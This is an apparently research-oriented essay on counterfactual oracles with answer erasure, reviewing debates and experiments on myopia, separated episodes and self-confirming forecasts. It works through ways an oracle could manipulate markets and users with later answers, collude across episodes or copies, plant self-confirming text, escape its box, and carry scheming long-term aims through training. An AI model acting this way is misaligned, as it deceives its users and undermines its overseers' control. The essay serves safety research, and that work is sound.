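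The formula for the squared error shows why this is plausible. The loss is (F − o)², and the update uses its slope with respect to the forecast, −2(F − o), which treats the outcome F as a fixed number. If an answer shifted F, the slope would not include that effect. But Christiano also granted that a model that achieved zero loss by tampering would receive no further corrections. So training doesn't push the model towards tampering, but it wouldn't stop a model that already tampered. He therefore treated the danger as a problem of inner alignment, which means ensuring that the goal a model acquires in training is the one its designers intended.

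Dai then worked out what that goal would have to be. Suppose the trained model itself searches for answers that serve some objective. That objective might be to minimise the real distance between its answer and the label, or to minimise the number the scoring machine produces. Both kinds of model behave identically in every training episode without tampering, so engineers can't distinguish them by their scores and would need some other method, such as examining the model's internal workings.

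Dai at first believed that a model that tries to minimise the real distance between its forecast and the training label would fully answer Turner. He soon changed his mind, because such a model could also shrink the distance by moving the label. If it had forecast a rise in the share price, it could break out of its box and buy shares. Designers want a model that minimises the distance "while pretending that it has no causal influence on the training label", even if it does have some. Dai called this a rather unnatural kind of agent and wondered whether training could ever reliably produce one.

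Such a model would be consequence-blind, in Rubi and Johannes's sense. If the model works out an estimate and reports it, its computation never treats the label as something its answer could change, so it has no such influence to ignore. If it instead chooses answers by searching through their consequences, it would have to leave their effects on the label out of the search, and training doesn't teach it to do so as long as its answers can't affect the label. Nobody in the exchange had evidence about which kind of model training would produce.

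Dai also lists problems that erasure doesn't address, such as a hostile agent gaining control of the training signal. He concludes that Armstrong and O'Rourke's description of their designs as "both safe and useful" seems wrong or misleading.

### What the training costs

At an erasure rate of 1%, it takes on average 1,000 / 0.01 = 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 training episodes. At a rate of 10%, it takes 10,000. In both cases, 1,000 answers go unread. With a lower rate, the oracle's early users lose fewer answers, but the oracle learns more slowly.

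Each label then takes a full prediction horizon to arrive. An oracle that answered 1,000 questions a day about share prices three months ahead would need 100 days to collect its 1,000 erasures, and three more months for the last labels. But the forecasts would overlap, and *Contest* describes both of Armstrong's designs as oracles that receive no further questions until the current episode has ended. Under that rule, episodes in which the answer is read end at once, but each erased episode would last three months, so 1,000 of them would take 250 years. With a horizon of one day, they would take a little under three years. Running several copies in parallel would be faster, but the episodes would overlap again.

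The delay also limits how fast the oracle can adapt. If it gets one question a day and the market starts behaving differently tomorrow, the next erasure is about 100 days away on average, and its label comes three months later. For roughly half a year, people would be reading forecasts from a model that hadn't yet learned about the change. Dai expects poor and possibly malign performance during this period.

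Asking questions in batches greatly reduces the number of episodes Alice needs. One draw can cover a whole list of questions, so she could ask for 100 share prices at a time. Ten erasures would then yield 1,000 labels and take only about 1,000 episodes. These labels would be less informative than 1,000 independent ones, since a crash moves all the prices together.

### What people can ask

Armstrong's contest offered $1,000 for questions that would be safe and useful, including $350 for the best question to a counterfactual oracle. He admitted that making the oracle safe also makes it less useful. Users can't hold a long conversation with it to clarify their terms, and its answers describe what would happen if no one read them.

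After seeing some of the entries, he added rules. Entrants had to decide how long each episode would last and how to calculate the outcome. The oracle could run only once per episode, and anyone who wanted to use several oracles on the same problem had to explain why that would work. The oracle also had to receive its score by the end of the episode, so someone had to estimate the outcome from what was known by then.

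The last rule excludes many questions, such as which research project will matter most in fifty years, unless the people asking are willing to let an episode run that long. They can instead ask which project a panel will rate most highly after one year, but then the oracle forecasts the panel's opinion, and a project that impresses people early will be ranked above a better one that starts slowly.

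In Armstrong's example, a million AI safety projects compete for money. The funders commit that, if erasure hides the oracle's answer, they will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare the results. They then ask the oracle which team it expects to outperform the others most consistently. An oracle that already maximises its reward should answer well, but the setup is a poor way to train one. If the scorer can judge the named team only when it is one of the two picked, the chance of scoring an answer is one in 500,000 after an erasure, or one in 50 million for each question at an erasure rate of 1%, so the model would learn from almost no questions.

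Dai won the prize for the best question to a counterfactual oracle with several entries that avoid this difficulty by asking the oracle to predict work that people would otherwise do themselves. In one, the oracle predicts the best posts that will appear on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, over some future period in which nobody has seen its answer. If erasure occurs, a machine-learning model compares the predicted posts with those that readers rated highest. If researchers read the answer instead, they get an approximation of their own future work ahead of time.

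The entry has the weakness that Turner pointed out, in a worse form. Scoring a share-price prediction only requires subtracting and squaring, but scoring an essay requires judging whether two texts are alike. Dai acknowledged that the oracle might write something that attacks the model doing the judging, in which case he would fall back on a simpler measure. In his later post, he raised a further doubt, that an oracle that can't predict human behaviour exactly might predict something like a human with non-human values.

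Forum researchers would write their posts whether or not an erasure happened, but for other questions, someone has to promise to produce the answer. One entrant proposed that the user promise that, if the oracle stays silent, they will write the most useful possible message to their past self a week later. The oracle has to predict that message, which might contain scientific papers or the locations of disasters.

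The promise has to be credible because the oracle predicts what the user will do, regardless of what the user has said. Suppose Alice makes this promise, but after a real erasure she would be busy and write only two lines. The oracle would then accurately predict two lines, and she would get those two lines in the 99 out of 100 episodes where she reads the output. Whenever she puts too little effort into her answer after an erasure, that answer also becomes a label that trains the model to predict more like it.

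At an erasure rate of 1%, keeping the promise costs Armstrong's funders an average of 2% of one team's annual budget per question. But after an erasure, they owe two full years of funding and have no answer from the oracle. They are in a similar position to the person Omega asks for $100 in Nesov's thought experiment. The funders are better off, because the two teams do real research and the result gives the oracle a label. Still, they would be wise to set the money aside before asking a question.

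### Subquestions during an erased episode

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, entered a scheme in which the person who does the work can consult the oracle. Suppose erasure hides the oracle's answer to a question Q. A person then answers Q, and may put any other question to the oracle along the way, with the same chance of erasure each time. An automatic system compares the person's answer with the hidden one. If M(Q) is the oracle's answer, H(Q | M) the answer of the person with the oracle's help, and d a measure of the distance between two texts, the loss is

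L = d(H(Q | M), M(Q))

The scheme is attractive because people with an oracle's help can answer harder questions than people alone. As the oracle learns to predict their answers, its help improves, and they can take on still harder questions. Hubinger conceded that the scheme does not guarantee inner alignment.

Dai asked whether the subquestions were safe, since the oracle might answer them partly to make the main question easier to predict. Suppose the main question is whether a bridge will open on time, and the person asks the oracle when the steel will arrive. An alarming answer would make the person almost certain to predict a delay, so the label would be easy to forecast. The scheme strains Dai's own requirement that labels arise without influence from the oracle, because the person who writes the label has read the oracle's other answers.

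Christiano saw no special danger. If the oracle answers each question only to do well on that question, then what it says about the steel is its best answer to that question. One could equally imagine that the person was consulting a different oracle. If the oracle instead aims for good results more broadly, it has a reason to make its later questions easier even when they come one at a time.

Dai still thought that subquestions differed from questions asked in sequence. In a sequence, manipulation can change which question comes next, but it doesn't improve the oracle's performance on any given question. With subquestions, manipulation can improve performance, because the answer about the steel changes the label for a question that the oracle has already answered. Christiano asked why this wouldn't also happen in a sequence, since the answer to the first question can affect both the second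 question and its outcome. Dai had assumed that each question would include a full record of earlier events, so that any such effect was already part of the question. He conceded that this wasn't safe to assume, because an oracle that escaped its box could give a later one a false record.

Another participant described an attack in which the oracle answers every question with the same text, a convincing argument that the reader should return that text as their own answer. A person who reads it in reply to a subquestion then submits it as the answer to the main question, where it perfectly matches the oracle's hidden answer. Erasure was meant to make such self-confirming predictions impossible, but this one occurs inside an erased episode. The attack works only for questions on which people consult the oracle, because the text scores badly when they work unaided.

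Hubinger suggested rewarding the oracle only when erasure hides the answers to the question and all its subquestions. That would restore the protection, but with three subquestions and an erasure rate of 1%, all four erasures would coincide only once in 100 million attempts. Hubinger proposed making erasure more likely with each further subquestion. Dai objected that when everything is erased, people would have to work through every subquestion by hand, and the number of subquestions grows exponentially with the number of levels. They would then run out of time and money, and an oracle that correctly predicted their work would have nothing useful to report.

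## Whether episodes can be kept separate

The case for erasure assumes that the oracle cares only about the reward of its current episode. Armstrong argues that designers can ensure this because they choose the reward and can define it so that nothing outside the episode counts. His critics reply that the choice of reward does not determine what a trained system will care about, so training may produce an oracle that also cares about other episodes. Such an oracle could use its later answers to make its earlier predictions come true.

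### Monday's prediction and Wednesday's answer

On Monday, Alice asks an oracle for a company's share price on Friday. It predicts 10, and erasure hides the prediction, so the episode stays open until Friday. On Wednesday, she asks how many thousand machines the company will sell this month. If she gets to see the answer, she passes it on to other investors. An honest answer leaves Friday's price at 6. If the oracle overstates sales by 2 thousand, investors buy and the price reaches 9.

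The overstatement cuts the squared error on Monday's prediction from (10 − 6)² = 16 to (10 − 9)² = 1. It also adds 2² = 4 to the expected squared error on Wednesday's own question, but that error counts only if erasure hides Wednesday's answer. With an erasure rate of 1%, an oracle that adds up its losses compares these two amounts:

Expected gain on Monday's prediction: 0.99 × 15 = 14.85

Expected cost on Wednesday's question: 0.01 × 4 = 0.04

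It will overstate the sales. If each unit of overstatement moves the price by 1.5, the best overstatement is about 2.65, which brings Friday's price to 9.98.

Erasure lowers the expected penalty for this kind of manipulation, because the accuracy of Wednesday's prediction so rarely affects the oracle's score. Overstating the sales raises the oracle's expected score at any erasure rate below 15/19, or about 79%. The oracle does not need to know that Monday's prediction is still awaiting its score. If it knows only that erasure had a 1% chance of hiding that prediction, the expected gain falls to about 0.15, which is still well above 0.04. An oracle with a steady stream of questions will usually have an erased prediction whose score it could improve. If it gets one question a day about prices three months ahead, there is a 60% chance at any moment that at least one of the last ninety predictions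 was erased and is awaiting its score.

Separate rewards remove the incentive. If only Wednesday's reward counts on Wednesday, the oracle ignores the 14.85 and would lose 0.04 by overstating. It therefore answers honestly, though the difference in reward is small.

*Contest* also forbids further questions during an episode, which gives a second protection. If Alice read Monday's answer, its reward is already fixed at zero. If erasure hid the answer, she waits until Friday's price is known before asking about sales. Either way, no earlier prediction is still waiting to be scored when the oracle answers her new question. This protection works even if the oracle tries to minimize its total loss across episodes, so it does not depend on the oracle's objective.

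The rule has to cover every oracle with a stake in the result. Armstrong and O'Rourke show why with their low-bandwidth oracle. Suppose Alice believes that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but her question has 1,024 possible answers, so she needs 10 bits. She could ask two oracles for half of the answer each. If she can check the first half by itself, she rewards the first oracle and shuts it down before starting the second. If she can check only the whole answer, both rewards are still undecided when she combines the halves, and each oracle can supply half of a message that frees them both. Because their episodes overlap, the oracles can collude even if each cares only about its own episode.

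The rule doesn't stop a non-myopic oracle from giving a worse answer on Monday to get an easier question on Wednesday. Erasure also means the oracle loses little expected reward by doing this, since Monday's accuracy counts only one time in a hundred.

Strict timing makes the oracle slow, so Alice might prefer to give Wednesday's question to a separate copy. That helps if the copy's goal does not include the score of Monday's copy and it cannot learn what Monday's copy predicted. Isolation can fail in practice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages. Under some decision theories, copies that reason alike could help each other even without messages.

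### Accuracy in foresight and in hindsight

Rubi and Johannes distinguish between an oracle that aims for the best expected accuracy when it makes a prediction and one that aims for the best accuracy once the outcome is known. These aims differ only if the oracle gets a chance to influence the outcome in between.

Wednesday gives the oracle such a chance. If it judges by foresight, it has no reason to influence Friday's price, because its best estimate on Monday was the right one to give even if the news has since turned bad. If it judges by hindsight, it still wants the price to reach 10. On Monday, it might even predict a price that it can use Wednesday to bring about, rather than the one it thinks most likely.

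Training on historical data does not distinguish these two policies either, because an oracle that learns from old share prices can never intervene between a prediction and its outcome. Rubi and Johannes say that foresight is clearly safer but that it is less clear how to select for it.

One might instead try to exclude the past by defining an episode as a short stretch of time, so that the oracle cares only about the state of the world until, say, this evening. Rubi and Johannes point out that the oracle would then care about past predictions again, because the world on any given day contains predictions from earlier days.

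If the day's score includes how accurate the oracle's outstanding predictions look at the end of the day, the overstatement improves the score on Wednesday itself, because it reduces the projected squared error of Monday's prediction from 16 to 1. Cutting the step from a day to an hour would not help, since the projected error changes as soon as investors hear the figure.

Suppose instead that only predictions that resolve during the day count. On Wednesday, the oracle has no incentive to influence Friday's price, but on Friday morning it does, and any answer it gives before the market closes could move the price towards 10. Shorter steps leave fewer such opportunities, but they also remove the incentive to forecast well on anything that resolves after the step ends, which rules out most useful questions. Rubi and Johannes think short steps may help against deceptive systems with long-term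 aims, but are not optimistic about using them for safe predictions.

It might be possible to build a long forecast out of one-step forecasts. *Recursive forecasting*, a post by Arun on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes such a scheme for a model that optimises only for rewards that arrive soon. Such a model would otherwise answer distant questions with whatever looks impressive now. Suppose the question is who will win an election on 7 November. In August the model forecasts its September answer, in September it forecasts its October answer, and in October it forecasts the result. Developers score each forecast against the next one and the last against the actual result. The September model has an incentive to avoid any mistake that the August model could foresee, so the best policy at every step should be an honest forecast of the result.

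This argument holds only if the rewards stay separate. Suppose the August forecast gave a candidate a 40% chance, and by September the news has raised it to 70%. A model that maximizes only its September reward reports 70%, because it predicts that it will report 70% in October. A model that minimizes the total loss along the chain reports 50% in September, 60% in October and 70% in November, because three errors of 10 percentage points have a total squared error of 0.03, while a single error of 30 points has one of 0.09. The gradual change reduces the loss on the August forecast, but readers get the 70% forecast two months late.

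Arun recognises that a model might learn to collude with its later instances, but is unsure how serious the risk is, since repeatedly answering one forecasting question gives the model little power over the world. A model might also become less myopic later in the chain if its developers have meanwhile trained it on longer tasks. Arun proposes the scheme but reports no experiments with it.

### Can training reach across the boundary?

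Whether an oracle is myopic depends on its training. Rubi and Johannes think it at least plausible that many training procedures produce myopic oracles by default, provided that predictions in training do not affect other questions or their outcomes. They add that current methods cannot guarantee or measure myopia. They think it unlikely that an oracle would be a hybrid that predicts myopically but uses the effect on other predictions to choose between two equally good answers.

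Readers of their essay disagreed about whether oracles would be myopic by default. One thought they obviously would be and wondered why anyone discussed the alternative. Another replied that myopia is easy to lose in practice, citing reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. A third thought myopia more likely than not, but noted that nothing in training on historical data pushes a model towards it.

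Live training with erasure should discourage manipulation somewhat. If the model overstates Wednesday's sales and erasure hides the answer, the scorer finds the error and training corrects it. But this can happen on only one Wednesday in a hundred, and it corrects only manipulation that makes the current answer worse. If the model chose between equally accurate answers by their effect on Monday's prediction, training would never correct it.

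In the discussion of Dai's post, a commenter called Ofer worried that training might reward influence across episodes even if it scores each episode separately. He described a simple algorithm that, after every episode, leaves the model unchanged if it achieved that episode's goal and otherwise sets all the model's parameters to new random values. Ofer argued that after a very long time this algorithm should settle on a model that achieves its goal in every future episode, if such a model exists.

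To illustrate, suppose an honest model succeeds in nine episodes out of ten, while a manipulative one succeeds in 999 out of 1,000 because it uses its answers to make later questions easy. The honest model lasts ten episodes on average and the manipulative one lasts 1,000. Even if random values produce the honest kind a hundred times as often, each kind will be in place about half the time. The algorithm therefore favours models that use their answers to improve their later results, even though it only ever considers one episode at a time.

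Dai replied that gradient descent seems different. Each update follows the loss of a single episode, so a change that makes the current answer worse counts as worse, even if it makes future answers better. In the Monday and Wednesday example, the overstatement brings Friday's price to 9. The update for Monday's question then moves the model's predictions in such cases down from 10 towards 9, without rewarding the answer that moved the price.

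Ofer agreed that he had misunderstood this and that his argument did not apply to gradient descent. He still thought it applied to evolutionary algorithms, which keep the models that do well and discard the rest. In a later note, he said the argument no longer seemed to him to apply to the learning algorithms in common use.

After this exchange, Dai wondered how anyone could tell in advance whether a learning algorithm keeps episodes separate. Ofer's algorithm seemed to consider only the current episode, and Dai had to simulate it in his head to see that it did not. Christiano knew of no mechanical test, but suggested asking whether the algorithm makes a model more likely to emerge if the model acts to raise its future rewards. Ofer's algorithm clearly does, because a model must do well in later episodes to last. Christiano said that most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least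 roughly, on the best reward within each episode.

His claim concerns the training algorithm, but a model can acquire aims that the algorithm never rewarded. Evan Hubinger therefore distinguished two ways training could produce a non-myopic model. Engineers might use a method that rewards performance across episodes, in which case they chose the wrong thing to reward. Or they might use an ordinary method and get a non-myopic model anyway, because such models are simpler or easier for training to find. Hubinger thought the second quite plausible.

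Dai doubted that a model would keep looking past the current episode during training. Such a model presumably has parameters that control how far ahead it looks. Looking past the current episode makes its performance in that episode worse, so gradient descent should keep adjusting those parameters until the model looks no further than the episode.

Hubinger based his answer on how reinforcement learning usually treats time. Within an episode, a discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards at each step. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Training ignores rewards from later episodes altogether instead of discounting them. Hubinger thought that if an agent works in the real world, where its actions in one episode affect the next, it would most naturally generalise by applying the same discount past the episode boundary, which exists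 only in the training set-up. A reward just after the end of a 100-step episode would then still have a weight of about 0.37 at the start of that episode.

Dai pointed out that an oracle trained by supervised learning has no such steps, since it gives one answer and receives one label. Any interest in other episodes would have to come from somewhere else, and gradient descent should gradually remove it. This seems the better argument for an oracle trained only to forecast. It is weaker for an oracle built from a general-purpose model, which may have learned to plan over long tasks before its first erasure. Dai conceded that training can go wrong in so many ways that researchers should probably try to solve inner alignment in general instead of ruling out one failure at a time.

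Even a model that cares only about the current episode might try to influence what happens outside it. Ofer imagined an oracle that gets people to run many "luckier" copies of it, for example on very reliable hardware or with the right answer already stored inside them. Although the oracle does not care about the copies, if 999 of them exist and it cannot tell whether it is one, it can reason that it is probably a lucky one and will score well. Christiano replied that training would still penalise this behaviour if it ever appeared there, so it is another inner alignment problem.

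### Experiments on hidden incentives

Hubinger gave population-based training, in which many models learn in parallel and the best replace the worst, as an example of a method that rewards performance across episodes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested what this method does to learners that are meant to be myopic. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when a learner's outputs change its own data, as when a news site drives away the readers whose clicks are hardest to predict. The incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and revealed if the learner would learn to act on it, given enough capacity and training.

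One of their tests resembles the Monday and Wednesday example. In each round, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other number's variance drops to 0 in the next round. If both variances are normally 1, a learner that always predicts 0 has an average squared error of 2 per round. A learner fails the test if it instead always predicts just over 0.5 for the first number, which adds about 0.25 to its error on that number but removes the error of 1 on the second, for a total of about 1.25.

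The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Its reward depends on what it does now and on what it did in the previous round:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the current round's reward and subtracts 1 from the next round's. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The agents were supposed to be myopic, counting only the current round's reward, so they should defect. Cooperation counts as failure because it means the agent is giving up reward now to get more in later rounds.

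Learners that used ordinary gradient methods passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training to the same learners. Every T rounds, this method ranked the learners by their results in the last round alone, replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changed settings such as the learning rate. When the population was large and T was small, the learners often failed both tests, although the reward had not changed and each learner still counted only the current round.

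Krueger and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that the outer method works over a longer period than the learners do, so it can select learners whose earlier actions led to more reward later. To check this, they replaced population-based training with a method that adjusted the agent to maximise its total reward over the last T rounds. Agents then cooperated only when T was greater than 1.

Population-based training caused failures even when T was 1, which a longer time scale cannot explain. The other suggested reason is that cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards it did not cause, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too. An agent that starts defecting earns 1/2 in the first round because it cooperated in the round before. When it defects again in the next round, its previous defection lowers its reward to −1/2, and it falls to the bottom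 of the ranking.

Krueger and colleagues looked for the same effect in Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the reward for each action, with no outer loop around it. If both previous actions were equally common, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would learn to defect. In 10 of 30 runs, it instead learned to cooperate most of the time, and its estimates for both actions hovered around −0.07. This required starting the agent with one invented memory of a defection that earned −1/2 and with cooperation as its previous action. Without that start, it always learned to defect. The result shows that a myopic learner can come to treat its present choice as evidence about its past one, but not how often this would happen elsewhere.

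The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment, so the benefit of cooperating in one round goes to the next learner in that copy. In both tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level seen without population-based training, and it eliminated them for Q-learning. The main exception was a population of ten learners with an interval of one round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

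The third experiment simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small network predicted which article each user would click. Showing users a type of article made them more interested in it, and users came back more often if the top article suited them, so users' interests and the mix of users changed under any training method. Over 20 trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed both interests and the mix of users faster, and changed interests more overall. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of user left.

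At the same level of accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. If that holds elsewhere, tests on weak oracles would miss the problem. Context swapping did not help in this experiment, perhaps because the copies of the site diverged until each had different best recommendations.

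The experiments used very small systems in environments built to contain the incentive, and the agents in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable parameter. The experiments show that scoring each round separately is not enough if something outside the learner selects for results over many rounds, but they cannot show that a large model would behave this way.

Engineers select in this way whenever they compare versions of a model. Suppose a company runs each version of its oracle for a quarter and keeps the one with the smallest total error. Even if every update during the quarter respects the episodes, a version's total error falls by 14.81 on average each time it overstates a Wednesday figure to support an open Monday prediction, so the company will tend to keep a version that does this. As in context swapping, the company could switch versions between questions, so that a different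 version answers on Wednesday from the one that made Monday's prediction. This would work less well if both versions had predicted 10, because each would then gain whenever the other moved the price.

### Where an episode really ends

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, defines the "incentivized episode" as the span of time over which training actively pressures a model to optimise. This can differ from the span that engineers call an episode. In the tests by Krueger and colleagues, the intended episode was one round, but population-based training could extend the incentivized episode. For the company that keeps its best version each quarter, selection extends it from one question to three months. Engineers therefore have to examine the whole training process to work out how long the incentivized episode is.

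The definition also limits what training can guarantee. Training pressures a model to do well within the incentivized episode, but it does not directly penalize the model for also caring about what comes afterwards. If a model with long-term aims scores well in every episode, perhaps to survive training, then training will not directly correct those aims.

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter try to separate episodes physically. Their agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who asks it for things and rewards its replies. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room. The agent might talk the operator into doing something for it outside, but by then its reward for the episode is already settled, so it has no reason to seek power outside the room.

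The counterfactual oracle relies on the same principle, since an episode whose answer will be read ends before anyone sees that answer. The boxed agent's operator reads every reply, so none are wasted, but the agent can gain by flattering or misleading the operator inside the room. The agent also cannot be rewarded for the accuracy of a forecast about next month unless the operator stays in the room until then.

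Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove their result for an idealised agent that maximises its reward within the episode and learns by comparing possible models of the world. They need an assumption to ensure that the agent eventually discards models in which events outside the room affect its reward. The reward stops when the door opens, but a neural network that had acquired longer-term aims in training could still use the operator to pursue them after that.

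## Whether a hidden answer leaves the outcome unaffected

If engineers keep episodes separate, an oracle cares only about its current question. Erasure then hides one answer, and the case for the design depends on the assumption that events unfold as if nobody had heard from an oracle. That assumption fails if people get the same information another way, most simply by asking again.

### Asking again after an erasure

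Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid anyone from putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If E₁ and E₂ are the erasures of the first and second oracles' answers, Alice wants to know E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected outcome if neither oracle influences it. But the first oracle earns its reward whenever its own answer is erased, whatever happens to the second's, so it reports E(F | E₁).

The company from Armstrong's experiment shows how far apart the two can be. Its profit is 6 without a forecast and 4.2 + 0.6p once a forecast p is public. Suppose Alice responds to every erasure by asking a second oracle and publishing its answer if she gets to read it. The second oracle expects nobody to ask a third, so it forecasts 6. Once public, that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. At an erasure rate of 1%, the first oracle therefore reports

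E(F | E₁) = 0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6 = 7.782

In 99 episodes out of 100, Alice reads this number and believes it is the profit the company would make without any forecast. It is almost 1.8 too high because of what she would do in the hundredth episode. Promising to follow the rule doesn't help if she would break it, since the oracle predicts what she will actually do. If she would break it half the time, the forecast is still about 6.89.

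Erasure still removes the first oracle's incentive to lie here. The second oracle's answer doesn't depend on the first one's hidden answer, so E(F | E₁, o) = E(F | E₁) still holds, and the first oracle does best by reporting its true expectation. But an erased episode no longer shows a world without oracles, so Alice gets an honest answer to a different question from the one she meant to ask.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* repeats the warning for its own oracle, which predicts what people would do in front of a blank screen. If they would routinely turn to another oracle, the first oracle's answers become harder to interpret and use. The design never actually blanks the screen, so its users wouldn't find out whether they would keep to the rule.

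### Questions that overlap

People can break the rule without noticing. Rubi and Johannes expect users to want an answer to every question, and so to ask the same thing repeatedly, perhaps reworded or in pieces. Suppose Alice asks for a company's share price on 1 June, and erasure hides the forecast. The next day, Bob asks for the company's total market value on 1 June. Anyone who knows the number of shares can work out the price from his answer. If erasure is drawn separately for each question, people will read Bob's answer in 99 out of 100 cases where Alice's is erased. Nearly every label used to train the oracle on the share price then comes from a market where people had the forecast anyway.

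When two questions are less closely related, the answer to one reveals less about the answer to the other, but the connection is harder to notice. For example, a forecast of an industry's sales gives investors some information about every company in it. Rubi and Johannes treat the repeated question as one case of a wider problem, that an oracle's answers are logically connected, so the ones people read carry information about the ones they don't.

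A ban on repeat questions needs no new training method, because the oracle would still learn from erased episodes. But the ban would have to cover everyone who might publish an answer before 1 June. Someone would also have to judge whether one answer implies another, which can take a lot of expertise.

Engineers might instead discard the label whenever a related answer gets out. This is safe only if the decision to ask again is independent of the outcome. If Alice asks again mostly when the share price has started to fall, the remaining labels will come disproportionately from episodes in which the price held up, and the oracle will learn to forecast too high.

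### What a missing answer tells people

Even if no other answer gets out, people may notice that one is missing. Investors who have received a forecast every morning for months might hold off trading on the morning it doesn't arrive. If their hesitation cuts the company's profit from 6 to 5.5, the oracle will forecast 5.5, because that is the profit in erased episodes.

Heitzig defines his "no-information baseline" as what people do when the oracle declines to answer, so silence counts as a message with its own effect. Armstrong's toy simulation had the same feature, since its learner came to predict what follows a published zero.

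A low erasure rate makes this worse. At 1%, a missing answer is unusual enough to attract attention. People would get used to erasures at a rate of 20%, but they would lose a fifth of their answers. Alice could release her answers after irregular delays, so that for a while nobody could tell an erased answer from a late one. For some questions, though, people have to know about the erasure. Armstrong's funders, for example, can't keep their promise to pay for two research teams unless they find out that an erasure has happened.

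### Two honest oracles and one self-confirming forecast

Alice can follow the rule herself, but she can't impose it on Bob, who has his own counterfactual oracle. Suppose both ask about the company that normally makes 6. Each oracle predicts what will happen if erasure hides its own forecast and people read the other's. Suppose also that investors respond only to the newest forecast, that both oracles predict this response correctly, and that erasures are rare enough to ignore.

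Alice's oracle answers before any other forecast exists and forecasts 6. Bob's oracle accounts for investors having seen the 6, so it forecasts 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. When Alice asks again, her oracle accounts for the 7.8 and forecasts 8.88. Bob's next forecast is about 9.53. The forecasts approach 10.5, the self-confirming value that erasure was supposed to avoid. After n steps the gap is 4.5 × 0.6ⁿ, so it falls below 0.03 after ten steps.

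If the oracles answer at the same moment and each can work out how the other reasons, they can skip the intermediate steps. If both forecasts, p and q, are honest, then p = 4.2 + 0.6q and q = 4.2 + 0.6p, and the only solution is 10.5 for both. Neither oracle has manipulated anyone, and neither could score better by changing its forecast while the other's stays the same.

Whether such a sequence settles depends on how strongly people respond to the forecasts. If a published forecast p leads to an outcome of a + bp, each step multiplies the forecast's distance from the self-confirming value by b, so the forecasts converge only if b lies between −1 and 1. When b is 0.6, they climb steadily towards that value. When b is −0.6, as when farmers see a forecast of high prices and plant more, they alternate between too high and too low by shrinking amounts. At −1.2 the swings grow, and at 1.2 the forecasts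 move further and further away in one direction. A self-confirming value still exists in the last two cases, and oracles that reason about each other could choose it immediately, but answering in turn would lead them away from it.

When there are several self-confirming values, the starting point affects which one a sequence of forecasts reaches. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and whose investors also read the answer. A published forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would be accurate. If the oracle declines to answer, her chance is 40%, the baseline. With Heitzig's formula for how people react, a sequence of honest forecasts that starts at 40% continues with 31%, 23% and 17% and settles at 10%, although no oracle preferred that result. A sequence that starts at 85% climbs to 90%. The 80% forecast is unstable, since a sequence that starts slightly above or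 below it moves away. Heitzig shows that repeated querying leads from the baseline to a self-confirming value whenever a higher forecast never lowers the outcome and people's reactions have no sudden jumps.

Rubi and Johannes illustrate the same problem with an example in which OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. If either oracle makes a forecast that isn't self-confirming, the other's honest forecast will differ from it, and the first then has to revise. This continues until the forecasts stop changing or the computing power runs out. Rubi and Johannes conclude that the pair in effect searches for a fixed point, even though each oracle was built to avoid one. They add that in a large group of oracles, hiding one member's answer changes almost nothing, so each member behaves like an oracle without erasure.

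The case is hypothetical, and it assumes that the forecasts affect the price of chips, which they could do even if the companies didn't publish them. If OpenAI bought chips early because of a forecast, its orders would push up the price that DeepMind's oracle had to predict.

Newer designs have not settled this question. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues for the safety of a predictor whose training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. The paper's guarantee covers a single predictor, and whether it holds when several interact is left to future work.

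### Learning from another oracle's effects

The oracles in these examples know about each other, but training can produce the same result when they don't. A commenter on Dai's post imagined several groups that each build a counterfactual oracle for the stock market and independently choose at random when to hide its forecast. When one group's forecast is hidden, people can still read the others. Each oracle therefore learns from outcomes that other oracles have influenced, and the commenter feared that they would all eventually learn to make manipulative predictions. Another participant vaguely agreed but asked for a specific example, and was given only the familiar one of a trusted oracle whose forecast of a falling share price comes true.

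Armstrong's company can serve as the example. Suppose Alice's and Bob's models both start by forecasting 6. In Alice's erased episodes investors have usually seen Bob's forecast, so the profit is about 7.8, and training moves her model up towards that number. Investors then see her higher forecasts in Bob's erased episodes, which moves his model up as well. If the draws are independent, both forecasts are sometimes hidden together and the profit is 6. The two models come to rest where

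p = (1 − ε)(4.2 + 0.6p) + 6ε

This gives 10.39 at an erasure rate of 1%, 9.52 at 10%, and 7.29 at 50%, which is still well above 6. Lowering the erasure rate wastes fewer answers but also reduces the protection.

Dai requires that the oracle have no causal influence on its label. This still holds within any one episode, because Alice's hidden forecast doesn't affect the profit. But it fails over the course of training, because her published forecasts affect what Bob's model learns, and his forecasts then affect her labels.

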